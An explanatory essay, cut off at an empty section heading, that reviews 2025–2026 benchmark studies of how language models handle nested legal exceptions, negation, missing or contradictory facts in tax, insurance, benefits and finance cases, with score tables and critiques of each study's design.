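Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In the chain "A unless B, unless C", C limits B and so restores the requirement A. The most detailed study of such chains is Simpson, Kozak and Doake's *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a working paper from the company Aethis. They wrote 225 cases under four sets of rules. Two sets cover parts of UK naturalization law, and the other two are an invented statute on spacecraft crews and an invented insurance policy for construction projects.

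The spacecraft statute requires "flight readiness", which means at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not if the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt in every case. Let A stand for flight readiness, B for being 60 or over, C for an orbital mission and D for 1,000 hours. An applicant passes if

A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

Consider someone aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence:

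1. A is false. The hours are sufficient, but there is no licence.
2. B is false, because 59 is less than 60. That makes (B ∧ ¬C) false whatever the mission.
3. D is true, because 1,000 hours is exactly enough.
4. False ∨ false ∨ true is true, so the applicant passes.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrongly rejected this applicant all three times. GPT-5-mini was right once, and GPT-5.4 was right every time. Overlooking an exemption after the main route has failed produces a false negative, the opposite of the error caused by skipping a condition joined by "and".

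Simpson and colleagues think most of the models treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age. This can be written as a scope error in which D only cancels C, reviving the age exemption for veteran pilots. The rule then becomes A ∨ (B ∧ ¬(C ∧ ¬D)), so nobody under 60 can benefit from D. The table compares this misreading with the models' answers, assuming that each applicant meets the statute's other requirements.

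| Applicant | Correct rule | If D only cancels C | Opus 4.6, correct runs | Sonnet 4.6, correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | Pass | Fail | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | Pass | Fail | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | Pass | Fail | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | Pass | Pass | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

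The misreading fits Opus's answers in the first three rows but not in the last. The applicant in the last row qualifies by the ordinary route and needs no exemption, so the orbital clause, which only withdraws the age exemption, shouldn't matter. Opus still rejected the applicant every time. It may have treated "orbital" as a separate ground for refusal, which would be another case of an exception becoming a requirement. Sonnet passed the 22-year-old, which doesn't fit the misreading well either, so different errors may have produced the same wrong verdict.

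### Scores by depth

Simpson and colleagues argue that the depth of nesting causes the failures. The scores below give the number of correct answers out of the total number of cases.

| Model | Life in the UK test, 1 level | English language, 2 levels | Spacecraft, 3 levels, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, 5 levels, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56/56 | 43/43 | 68/68 | Not retested | 56/58 | 74/74 |
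| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56/56 | 43/43 | 61/68 | 67/68 | Not tested | 74/74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56/56 | 43/43 | 62/68 | 60/68 | Not tested | 72/74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56/56 | 42/43 | 51/68 | Not retested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 68/68 | Not tested | 74/74 |

The March figures fall from left to right as the rules get deeper, but the sets differ in much more than depth. The two shallow sets use real British rules, which may have been in the models' training data, while the two deep sets use invented texts. The number of facts per case also varies, from four in the shallowest set to 14 in the insurance cases. The team wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed, although they report the same kind of failure in the original 48. One small model, GPT-5-nano, got only 21 of the 43 English-language cases right, so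 it was already making many errors well before the third level.

One of GPT-5.4's two insurance errors in March also seems to have a cause other than nesting. The policy removes a limit for projects worth at least £500 million. GPT-5.4 applied this correctly to a project worth £800 million but wrongly refused an otherwise identical claim at exactly £500 million. It had evidently followed the chain of exceptions to the end and then misjudged "at least". A similar mistake could explain the result for the 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours, but not the result for the 25-year-old with 1,500.

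A better design would start with one rule and add exceptions one at a time, keeping the subject, length and number of facts the same.

### The same names, different scores

Simpson and colleagues repeated parts of the benchmark about six weeks later. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, up from 61, while Sonnet 4.6 got 60, down from 62. GPT-5.4 now got all 58 insurance cases right, along with 16 new ones. The model names were the same, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a new version. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3, so nobody could repeat that model's results.

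Sonnet's loss of two cases could be chance. Opus's gain is harder to dismiss. In March the team had run its seven failed cases ten more times each and got 70 wrong answers. If the chance of a correct answer on each run were *p*, the chance of 70 failures would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁰, and this falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 4.2%. By April, Opus had only one failure left, so at least six of those seven cases had come right. (The team's summary also says Opus got every one of the seven wrong three times out of three, which doesn't match the single success it records for the 25-year-old.)

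What changed is less certain. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the providers altered the models without notice. They say the prompt and test software were the same in both rounds, but the paper lists different scripts for the original benchmark and the replication. Their software had caused false results before. An early version of the paper scored GPT-5.3 at 3 out of 11 on a set of exception-chain cases because the software had cut off some responses before the answer and counted them as wrong. The corrected score was 7.

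Their practical point holds either way. A firm that tested Opus 4.6 in March would have had an outdated estimate of its errors by April, with no sign of the change in the model's name.

### Twenty harder cases

With the best models at or near full marks, the team wrote 20 more insurance cases that each combine several traps. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at "low" reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting. Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison, got 18. With only 20 cases, these scores are statistically indistinguishable. The 95% confidence interval is 70% to 97% for 18 correct and 84% to 100% for 20 correct.

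Three of the four set-ups failed the same case. The policy never pays to repair a defective part. It pays for damage that the part's failure causes to sound property, but not for "access damage", which builders do to sound property just to reach the defect. On projects worth £100 million or more, the policy restores cover for access damage unless the defect was in the design. The case concerns access damage on a £200 million project where the defect had caused no other damage. The three set-ups answered that the policy covers it. According to the answer key, it does not, because the large-project rule applies only to claims that pass an earlier test, and this claim fails that test.

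This may be a real failure to follow the order of the clauses, since the source text the models read includes a comment on exactly this gap. But the paper's plain-English summary of the policy says that large projects get access damage back, so the models' answer is understandable. The paper's primary author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance material, and no construction-insurance professional has checked it, so the models' shared disagreement with the answer key is weak evidence that they share a reasoning defect.

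### A prompt that traded one error for another

All the errors in the March baseline were false negatives, whereas GPT-3's errors on SARA had tended to be false positives. To reduce the false negatives, Simpson and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. Opus 4.6's false negatives on the spacecraft cases fell from seven to four, but its false positives rose from zero to 20, and its score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68. A second run gave the same totals, though some of the failures were on different cases.

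In the new errors, Opus passed applicants with 499 flight hours, applicants whose medical certificates had expired, and people relying on the age exemption for orbital missions. The exemptions in the formula excuse only flight readiness, not an expired medical certificate, so Opus seems to have applied an exemption from one requirement to another. The prompt had made Opus more likely to find exemptions, but no better at working out what each one covers.

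GPT-5.4 was hardly affected, going from no errors to one. The experiment also tested only this one rewritten prompt. The team planned to compare three others, using worked examples, self-criticism and a separate evaluation of each route, but had not run them by July 2026. So the result is a warning about one plausible instruction on one model that was already improving for other reasons, and it doesn't establish that prompting must trade one kind of error for the other.

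### The verdict came first

The benchmark's standard prompt asked for a short structured reply with an "eligible" field, which takes true or false, followed by a "reasoning" field. The model therefore had to give its verdict first, so the explanation could only justify it. Only reasoning in a hidden chain of thought, before the reply began, could help produce the verdict.

At its default setting, GPT-5.4 did no such extended reasoning on any of the 20 harder cases, so its default score measures immediate answers. At low effort it reasoned on all of them and solved the access-damage case that it had otherwise missed. The paper records no hidden reasoning for the Claude models either. In most of these runs, there may have been no argument before the answer, so the paper's name for the failure, "exception chain collapse", may wrongly suggest an argument that fails partway through.

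The team informally tried "think step by step" early on and says it made no material difference, but kept no systematic record. If the reply still had to start with the verdict, the instruction had little chance to help. Putting "reasoning" before "eligible" would have been an easy and informative test.

The team later withdrew a finding on this question. Earlier versions of the paper reported that GPT-5.4 scored 7 out of 11 on exception chains at low reasoning effort, compared with 10 out of 11 at the default. When the team repeated the test with full logging, low effort scored 11 out of 11. They found no saved script that reproduced the original figure, and they now suspect a software fault. The remaining evidence on chain of thought is that small set and the one extra case among the 20. Both favor reasoning before answering, but neither is large enough to show how much it helps.

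Prompt format can greatly affect such scores. On a LegalBench task about contract clauses, the same team found that GPT-5.4 got 54% right with the benchmark's usual worked examples in the prompt and 93% without them. With the examples, it answered "yes" almost every time.

All three authors work for Aethis, which develops a rule engine for such decisions and is piloting it in UK immigration work. The paper presents the engine, one of the repairs discussed later, as the alternative to relying on a language model. The engine's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the formal rules it runs also supply the benchmark's correct answers. To their credit, Simpson and colleagues have published the cases and results, withdrawn a finding that suited them and reported the improvements that weakened their case. The failures of March 2026 are probably real, but they are poor evidence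 that models which reason before answering have the same weakness now.

### Which clause does the "unless" limit?

With a real statute, someone has to work out which clause each exception belongs to before there is a formula to evaluate, a step the spacecraft example skips. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this step directly. Its benchmark, NormBench, has 2,290 items, most of them Chinese legal provisions, with some from US tax law, the GDPR and corporate policies. The model must turn each provision into a tree of its conditions and exceptions and tie each branch to the exact words that support it. Legally trained annotators corrected every reference tree.

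The team calls the failure they are looking for "silent scope omission", in which a model applies a general rule and drops a nested exception without any sign in the output that it has done so. They scored the links between clauses from 0 to 1, counting both the correct links a model missed and the wrong ones it added:

| Model | No exception | One exception | Nested exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
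| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Chen and colleagues also compared provisions of similar length and still found that the more deeply nested ones were harder. That result is therefore better evidence on depth than the comparison between immigration, spacecraft and insurance rules.

The scores are very low even for provisions without exceptions, partly because the task is strict. A model loses credit if it picks slightly different words from the annotators. Even the annotators agreed on the pattern of attachments only 66% of the time before discussing their differences. On another measure, based on the shape of the tree rather than the exact words, the models did no worse on nested provisions, and Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek did better. The models often recognized an exception to an exception but attached it to the wrong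 passage.

Translation also affects scope. The models received 500 Chinese provisions and their official English versions. Opus 4.5 produced trees of similar quality in both languages, but the two trees for the same provision often differed, with an average structural match of 0.38 out of 1. In some pairs, a proviso that clearly limited the preceding exception in Chinese read like an independent condition in English.

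These results all concern generated trees. A model that draws a poor tree might still apply the provision correctly in a trace, where it needs only the clauses that matter to one person's facts. The same study includes a small check on final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 28% of LegalBench questions whose statute contained an exception, and 26% of those where another model judged that the exception affected the result. For GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the figures were 48% and 42%. Both models did somewhat worse when the exception mattered, but not nearly as badly as the tree scores might suggest.

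### Negation outside nested rules

Language models had trouble with negation long before these benchmarks. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3 and related models often ignored the word "not", and larger models sometimes did so more often than smaller ones.

Some recent models still misread negations. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by inserting a negation into questions with known answers. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid is correct. On questions they had first answered correctly, the models gave the same answer to the negated version between 37% and 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%.

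Models generally repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced the cause inside several open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3. A negation weakened the original answer, such as Madrid, and strengthened a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris for capitals. It did not make the model identify Madrid and then rule it out. If the original answer was strong enough, the model still gave it.

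Few people would ask questions this odd, and the answers are open-ended, whereas a statutory condition is either met or not. Still, the mechanism suggests one way a model might misread a negation in a statute. A model that strongly associates "spouse", "exemption" and "joint return" might keep that association despite a "not" in the text. The study did not test this.

The wording of a negation can also affect accuracy. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models, most of them open, on 14,320 short prompts about what follows from words such as "probably" and "might". Asking whether a conclusion was "not correct" instead of "incorrect" changed accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points, though the two questions are logically equivalent. The team acknowledges that ordinary usage may explain part of this difference, since "Is it not correct that ...?" often invites the answer yes.

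They also found that most models leaned towards either "yes" or "no" whatever the question. To expose this, they measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance. In the spacecraft results, Opus 4.6 made only false negatives under the plain prompt and mostly false positives under the revised one. That change may partly reflect a similar lean, this time towards "eligible", rather than a better grasp of the rule.

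The best results come from a test in which the rules are explicit and the models reason before they answer. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, generated sets of short rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", with negations nested eight deep. The prompt specified how to read "not". One option was the closed-world reading that Prolog uses, and another allowed a third value, "undefined". The third value matters for loops like this one:

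1. b is true if c is not.
2. c is true if d is not.
3. d is true if b is not.

If b is true, rule 3 gives no support for d, so d is false. Then rule 2 makes c true, which leaves b without support. Assuming b is false leads to a contradiction in the same way, so b is undefined.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four readings that the team tested. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect except with "undefined", where it scored 81%, mainly because it recognized the loop but then turned "undefined" into "false". Three open models scored between 31% and 74% across models and readings. They also changed their answers more than half the time when the team put the same rules in a different order, which Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did.

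Unlike most work on negation, this study looked at traces as well as answers. A program searched the traces for the truth values the models stated at two key points. In the 724 checkable traces from the three stronger models, it found no conflicts with the correct values. For the open models, it found conflicts in between 14% and 38% of checkable traces. These rates are approximate because the program relied on matching text patterns.

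In Bao and colleagues' study, the open models' accuracy changed only modestly and in no common direction as nesting depth rose from zero to eight, whereas in NormBench accuracy fell sharply as soon as exceptions were nested. The most likely reason is that Bao and colleagues put each "not" in its own short sentence, which made clear what it applied to. In a statute, the model first has to work this out from a long sentence. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

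Across the two autumn 2026 studies, Sonnet 5 followed eight levels of negation without a mistake, but when asked what something was not, it repeated its original answer about two times in five.

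## Premises the facts do not confirm

A model can read every negative in section 151(b) correctly and still lack a fact it needs. Suppose the description covers Alice and Bob's marriage, Bob's lack of gross income, Alice's separate return and the identification number on it, but nothing about whether anyone else supported Bob. The trace runs:

1. Bob is Alice's spouse, and he had no gross income. Met.
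2. Bob was not another taxpayer's dependent. Met.
3. The couple made no joint return. Met.
4. Alice may claim the exemption.

Line 2 is an unconfirmed premise. It is probably true, since few married men are someone else's dependents, but nothing in the description supports it. D is therefore unknown in the formula for the exemption, and because the other conditions hold, the result is unknown too.

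Working out the answer once with D true and once with D false shows whether the missing fact matters. If Bob had earned $500, Alice would lose the exemption both times, and nobody would need to ask about his mother. Here the two answers differ, so the outcome depends on the missing fact.

A model might have written line 2 because it filled the gap with the likeliest value, or because it made the closed-world assumption and took whatever the description leaves out to be "no" or zero. Both habits produce the same sentence for Bob, but they give different results when the likeliest value is something else. If the description mentions Alice's job but not her pay, a model that guesses the likeliest value gives her a salary, while a model that makes the closed-world assumption gives her none.

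The facts can also contradict each other. The description might call Bob his mother's dependent in one sentence and nobody's dependent in another, and the trace might use only the second. Someone who checks line 2 against the facts will find a sentence that supports it but has to keep reading to find the one that contradicts it.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort responses to a missing premise into five kinds. Applied to Bob, with the value their training method gives each, they are:

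- Silent invention (−1): "Bob was nobody's dependent, so Alice may claim the exemption."
- Stated assumption (−0.3): "Assuming Bob was nobody's dependent, Alice may claim the exemption."
- Abstention (0.3): "The facts do not settle whether Alice may claim the exemption."
- Conditional answer (0.6): "Alice may claim the exemption only if Bob was not another taxpayer's dependent."
- Question (1): "Was Bob anyone else's dependent in 2017?"

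The penalty for a stated assumption seems harsh for legal work. Lawyers often give opinions on stated assumptions, and Alice could correct this one if it were wrong, which she couldn't do if the model had left it unstated.

### Legal defaults

Some unstated premises are legitimate because a rule supplies them. A legal presumption treats a fact as true until someone shows otherwise. For example, many legal systems presume that a person missing for seven years is dead. A burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence leaves a question open. The person who sets a problem can also state a closed-world convention, under which anything not stated or implied by the facts is treated as false.

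These defaults can give opposite answers. Under Prolog's closed-world convention, Alice gets the exemption. In a dispute with the tax authorities, however, the taxpayer generally has to prove that she is entitled to a deduction, so Alice loses if the question stays open. An adviser interviewing Alice should ask her instead of using either default. A trace that relies on a default should therefore include the default and its source. Most husbands are nobody's dependents, which is a reason to expect a "no" but isn't a legal rule.

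Inferring anything from an omitted fact is especially unreliable when the person describing the case doesn't know the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers may leave out facts because they don't realize those facts matter. Alice, for example, may not know that Bob's relationship with his mother affects her tax.

For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits, and withheld critical facts from 56% of them. Their detailed prompt told models to assume that a claimant was able and available for work "unless explicitly stated otherwise", but not to assume other unstated facts. The team supplied this default because adjudicators check availability routinely, and left disputed facts, such as the severity of misconduct, open.

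The team first tried a plain prompt without these instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents, correctly labeled only 8% of the incomplete cases undecidable. Gemini 3 did so for 15% and GPT-5.2 for 30%. All four got between 84% and 90% of the complete cases right. Sonnet labeled the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The plain prompt included a request for a "clear determination", which must have made the models more likely to decide.

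With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.2 recognized 90% of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68%. When the team added chain-of-thought prompting to the same instructions, the model recognized 57% of the incomplete cases and was 87% accurate on complete ones. Reasoning step by step apparently made GPT-5.2 more willing to decide, whether or not it had the facts. The team scored the final determinations, so the results don't show what the model wrote about missing facts in its reasoning.

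### When a list is complete

Silence can also settle a fact if the record is complete. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, define when it does. Let S(q) be everything the question asks about and S(E) everything the evidence covers completely. If the evidence doesn't mention something, the answer is "no" only when

S(q) ⊆ S(E)

meaning that the evidence covers the whole question. A complete register of every taxpayer's dependents would show whether Bob was one of them. Alice's own return lists all of her dependents but nobody else's, so Bob's absence from it proves nothing about his mother.

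Min and colleagues tested three smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on pairs of questions with identical facts but different coverage. In the hardest pairs, the model had to infer from the type of source whether a list was complete. Across four main prompts, the models were right 82% to 100% of the time when the list was complete, but at most 28% when it was partial. They mostly assumed a list was complete unless told otherwise.

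When the prompt stated the rule, also asking for step-by-step reasoning improved overall accuracy for all three models. But on the partial lists in those hardest pairs, it lowered accuracy by four points for Qwen and six for Haiku, while raising it by seven for Gemma.

### Tax cases with defective facts

In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) used 91 of SARA's tax calculations to make 78 versions with a necessary number removed and 108 with an added statement that contradicted an existing one. The models had to return the amount of tax, or "null" if the facts did not determine it.

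In one case, Alice was paid $39,212 in 2017, was married to Bob and filed separately. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated her tax as $6,621. When the description stated only that Alice "had income", the model returned null. When the description included her salary but stated that the couple filed both separately and jointly, the model again returned $6,621.

The team ran six models three times each and accepted answers within 10% of the correct amount. The figures are percentages.

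| Model | Clean cases: correct | Number removed: abstained | Contradiction: abstained | Contradiction: original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 64.5 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 92.3 | 4.6 | 76.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 7.4 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 85.0 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

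When a number was missing, the models abstained on between 27% and 92% of cases and returned the original answer on at most 1.3%. The low rate of original answers is weak evidence of caution, because a model that invents a salary is also unlikely to calculate a tax within 10% of the original. Qwen3.7-Plus abstained least and returned $0 on as many as 47% of these cases. Treating the missing pay as zero would give that result, but we can't tell from the answer alone whether Qwen did so.

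When the inserted statement created a contradiction, the four accurate models abstained on no more than 15% of cases and returned the original answer on 63% to 76%. On the remaining 19% to 32%, they gave a different dollar amount without any warning, possibly because they followed the inserted statement or miscalculated.

Sadowski and Chudziak removed only numerical facts and contradicted only categorical ones, such as filing status, so the gap between the results for missing and contradicted facts may partly reflect the type of fact.

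The two models that answered without extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 30% and 18% on clean cases, while the four that reasoned first scored 89% to 97%. But the required format was a single number, so the first two had nowhere to do the arithmetic. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the format, or from any difference in ability between the models.

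Sonnet abstained on 43% of the contradictory cases, and the reason is unclear. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute this to general uncertainty, because Sonnet's errors on the contradictory cases it did answer were about as large as its errors on clean ones. But it abstained on only 16.5% of clean cases, so it may have detected some of the contradictions.

### Asking the same model to check

In a separate call, Sadowski and Chudziak gave each model the same statute, facts and question. Instead of calculating the tax, the model had to check the facts and label the input as sound, missing a fact or contradictory. The four accurate models now flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini had earlier calculated a tax of $6,621 for Alice and Bob, but in this check it identified the contradiction in their facts, which described them as filing both jointly and separately.

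The team then built a "contradiction gate", which discards the calculated answer whenever the check reports a contradiction.

| Model | Contradictions flagged by the check | Abstained without gate | Abstained with gate | Accuracy lost on clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.2% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 75.3% | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0 |
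| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.5% | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0 |

The gate adds one call per case. It lowers accuracy when the check wrongly flags a clean case that the model had answered correctly. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet lost no accuracy this way, partly because they had already answered so many clean cases incorrectly.

Recalculating the tax was a poor substitute for checking. The team compared each model's three answers and treated disagreement as a warning, which caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. However, four of the six models ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, so their answers were unlikely to differ.

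The check worked much better on some contradictions than on others. These are the results for the four accurate models:

| Contradictory fact | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filing status | 38 | 95% to 97% |
| Marital status | 49 | 78% to 83% |
| Number of dependents | 21 | 30% to 59% |

A couple can't file both jointly and separately for the same year. But "Alice has a child" and "Alice has no dependents" can both be true, because the child may be too old or fail another test in section 152. Some of the apparent misses on dependents may therefore be correct readings of the law. The percentages are also imprecise because there are only 21 such cases.

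### Why the checker called sound cases incomplete

The checker labeled 80% of the clean cases as missing a fact, ranging from 60% to 98% across the six models. It gave the same label to at least 95% of the cases from which the team had removed a number, so the label barely separates clean cases from incomplete ones. A gate that acted on "missing" as well as "contradiction" would have blocked most of the cases the models could solve.

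Still, the checker was right that some relevant facts were missing. Its explanations mentioned details such as the taxpayer's age, blindness and itemized deductions, which affect the tax but which SARA's descriptions often omit. SARA's answer key is based on the assumption that Alice is under 65, is not blind and has no unmentioned deductions, and a model has to assume the same to calculate the expected amount.

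The models thus treated unstated facts as false when they calculated the tax but as missing when they checked the facts. According to the paper, the models were asked in the checking prompt whether the facts were sufficient but were given no rule for interpreting unstated facts. If the prompt had included the closed-world convention, the "missing" label might have been useful.

Sadowski and Chudziak recorded no traces, so it is harder to say why the models missed contradictions while calculating. A model may have overlooked the conflict, or it may have noticed it and chosen one of the conflicting values. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that the calculation can continue because a contradiction provides two usable values, whereas a missing number leaves a step without one.

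The instructions may also have contributed. The calculation prompt allowed "null" when the facts did not determine an answer, but it isn't obvious that this covers contradictory facts, which in classical logic imply every conclusion. For example, if Alice filed jointly, then "Alice filed jointly or owes nothing" is true. If she also did not file jointly, it follows that she owes nothing, and the same steps would prove that she owes a million dollars.

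Abstaining is the sensible response, but it is a convention, so the prompt should state it. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) acknowledges that its benchmark scored abstention as correct when premises conflicted but did not tell the models this.

The checking prompt, by contrast, offered "contradiction" as an answer. A similar option helped some models in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, a 2025 paper that gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about where places lay on a map. Its prompt asked them to either infer a relation or point out the inconsistency. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini flagged 91% and 99% of the sets, while GPT-4o flagged 15%. A calculation prompt that listed conflicting facts as a reason to return "null" might therefore narrow the gap in the tax results without a second call.

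### Reasoning training and abstention

The reasoning models' success with the maps is surprising given the best-known result on abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, where their training had improved accuracy.

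Their traces contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. Letting the models reason for longer generally made them more accurate, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the team varied its reasoning effort.

Newer studies mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions had a larger performance gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. They identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their traces, then continued reasoning. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT-5.4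 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, looked at what happens after a model notices the gap. One of their problems asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call that drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the initial rate. With r for that rate in dollars, the most anyone can say is that the call costs

16r + (20 × 0.20) = 16r + 4

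dollars. A model that gives a single figure has invented r.

Researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, 404 unanswerable questions, and an automated judge read the traces and answers separately. For nearly four out of five questions, the model explicitly identified the missing premise or another defect in its trace. In 42.7% of those cases, it answered anyway. This comes to about a third of all the questions and accounts for most of the model's failures. A two-sentence prompt telling the model to answer if it could and otherwise abstain raised its success on unanswerable questions from 47% to 75%, with hardly any unnecessary abstentions.

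Training probably causes this by rewarding definite answers. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on solvable problems and rewarded each correct answer. The model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 84% to 94%, but its score for handling missing premises, which favors asking about them and penalizes silently inventing them, fell from 22.8 to 8.7. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. Training that also included incomplete problems raised Qwen3-8B's score to 51.7, so reasoning training does not in itself cause the decline.

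None of this explains the map result, but reasoning may help a model find a contradiction more than it helps the model stop when a premise is missing. Finding a contradiction requires comparing statements, and the prompt had made reporting one a valid answer. When a premise is missing, even a small model often notices early and then has to stop.

### Missing premises in finance

Finance poses similar problems, because tax and accounting rules often depend on facts that a client doesn't mention. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed necessary premises from professional exam questions in English and Chinese. One question originally stated that a bond's yield would fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The revised version asks how far the yield will fall without giving enough information to work it out. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and reported 85% confidence.

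The abstract reports consistent drops in performance when conditions are missing, but the results are mixed. General-purpose models became more accurate on the English questions when premises were removed. GPT-5.1-mini rose from 81% to 89% in English but fell from 81% to 68% in Chinese. The higher English scores are weak evidence of better judgment, because the revised questions still had a reference answer and a lucky guess could count as correct.

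In a more informative test, the team replaced the reference answer with "none of the above" and checked whether models that chose it could name the missing premise.

| Model, English questions | Chose "none of the above" | Identified the missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 20.7% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3% | 29.2% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 8.4% |
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5% | 42.5% |

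The models gave no correct reason for most of these correct choices. On the Chinese questions, GPT-OSS-120B chose the right option 85% of the time but identified the missing premise only 1% of the time. The paper lists identical scores for three reasoning models with and without the "none of the above" option, so some of the figures may be in the wrong column. Even if they are, the gap between choosing the right option and explaining it is too large to ignore.

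In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) at the finance company TIFIN tested more recent models on Indian mutual funds. They asked how much an investor would receive from selling a fund. The investor lived outside India, so the fund had to withhold 31.2% of the Rs. 52,835 gain. This left the investor with Rs. 536,350, instead of the Rs. 552,835 a resident would have received.

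When the team removed the investor's residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that residency was missing. No legal default supports assuming that the investor is a resident, and asking about residency would have settled which figure applied.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better in a related test where a tool could supply the missing facts. They looked up what they needed without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 runs, which covered this case and another that depended on gains from earlier sales. The test shows that they will look up a fact that exists, but not what they would do if the profile were blank. Yadav and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro because it had failed in early trials, so its 20 failures don't indicate how common the problem is.

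## The wrong clause and the wrong fact

Alice married Charlie in 2018. Charlie is Bob's father, and Dorothy is Bob's mother. Does Alice bear to Bob the relationship in section 152(d)(2)(C)? This SARA question has no missing facts and no negation, and answering it mostly takes a look at a list. Section 152(d)(2) sets out who counts as a relative of the taxpayer, beginning with:

- (A) children and their descendants
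- (B) siblings and stepsiblings
- (C) parents and their ancestors
- (D) stepparents

GPT-3 reasoned that Alice is Charlie's wife, that Charlie is Bob's father and that Alice is therefore Bob's stepmother. It then answered that (C) applied. Stepmothers come under (D), so the correct answer is no.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who report the case, conclude that GPT-3 confused the two subparagraphs. But the trace doesn't include what (C) covers, so GPT-3 may instead have skipped the comparison, or it may have counted a stepmother as a mother, which would be misreading a word rather than confusing the subparagraphs. A line stating what (C) covers would have shown which error occurred.

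### Numbers, references and roles

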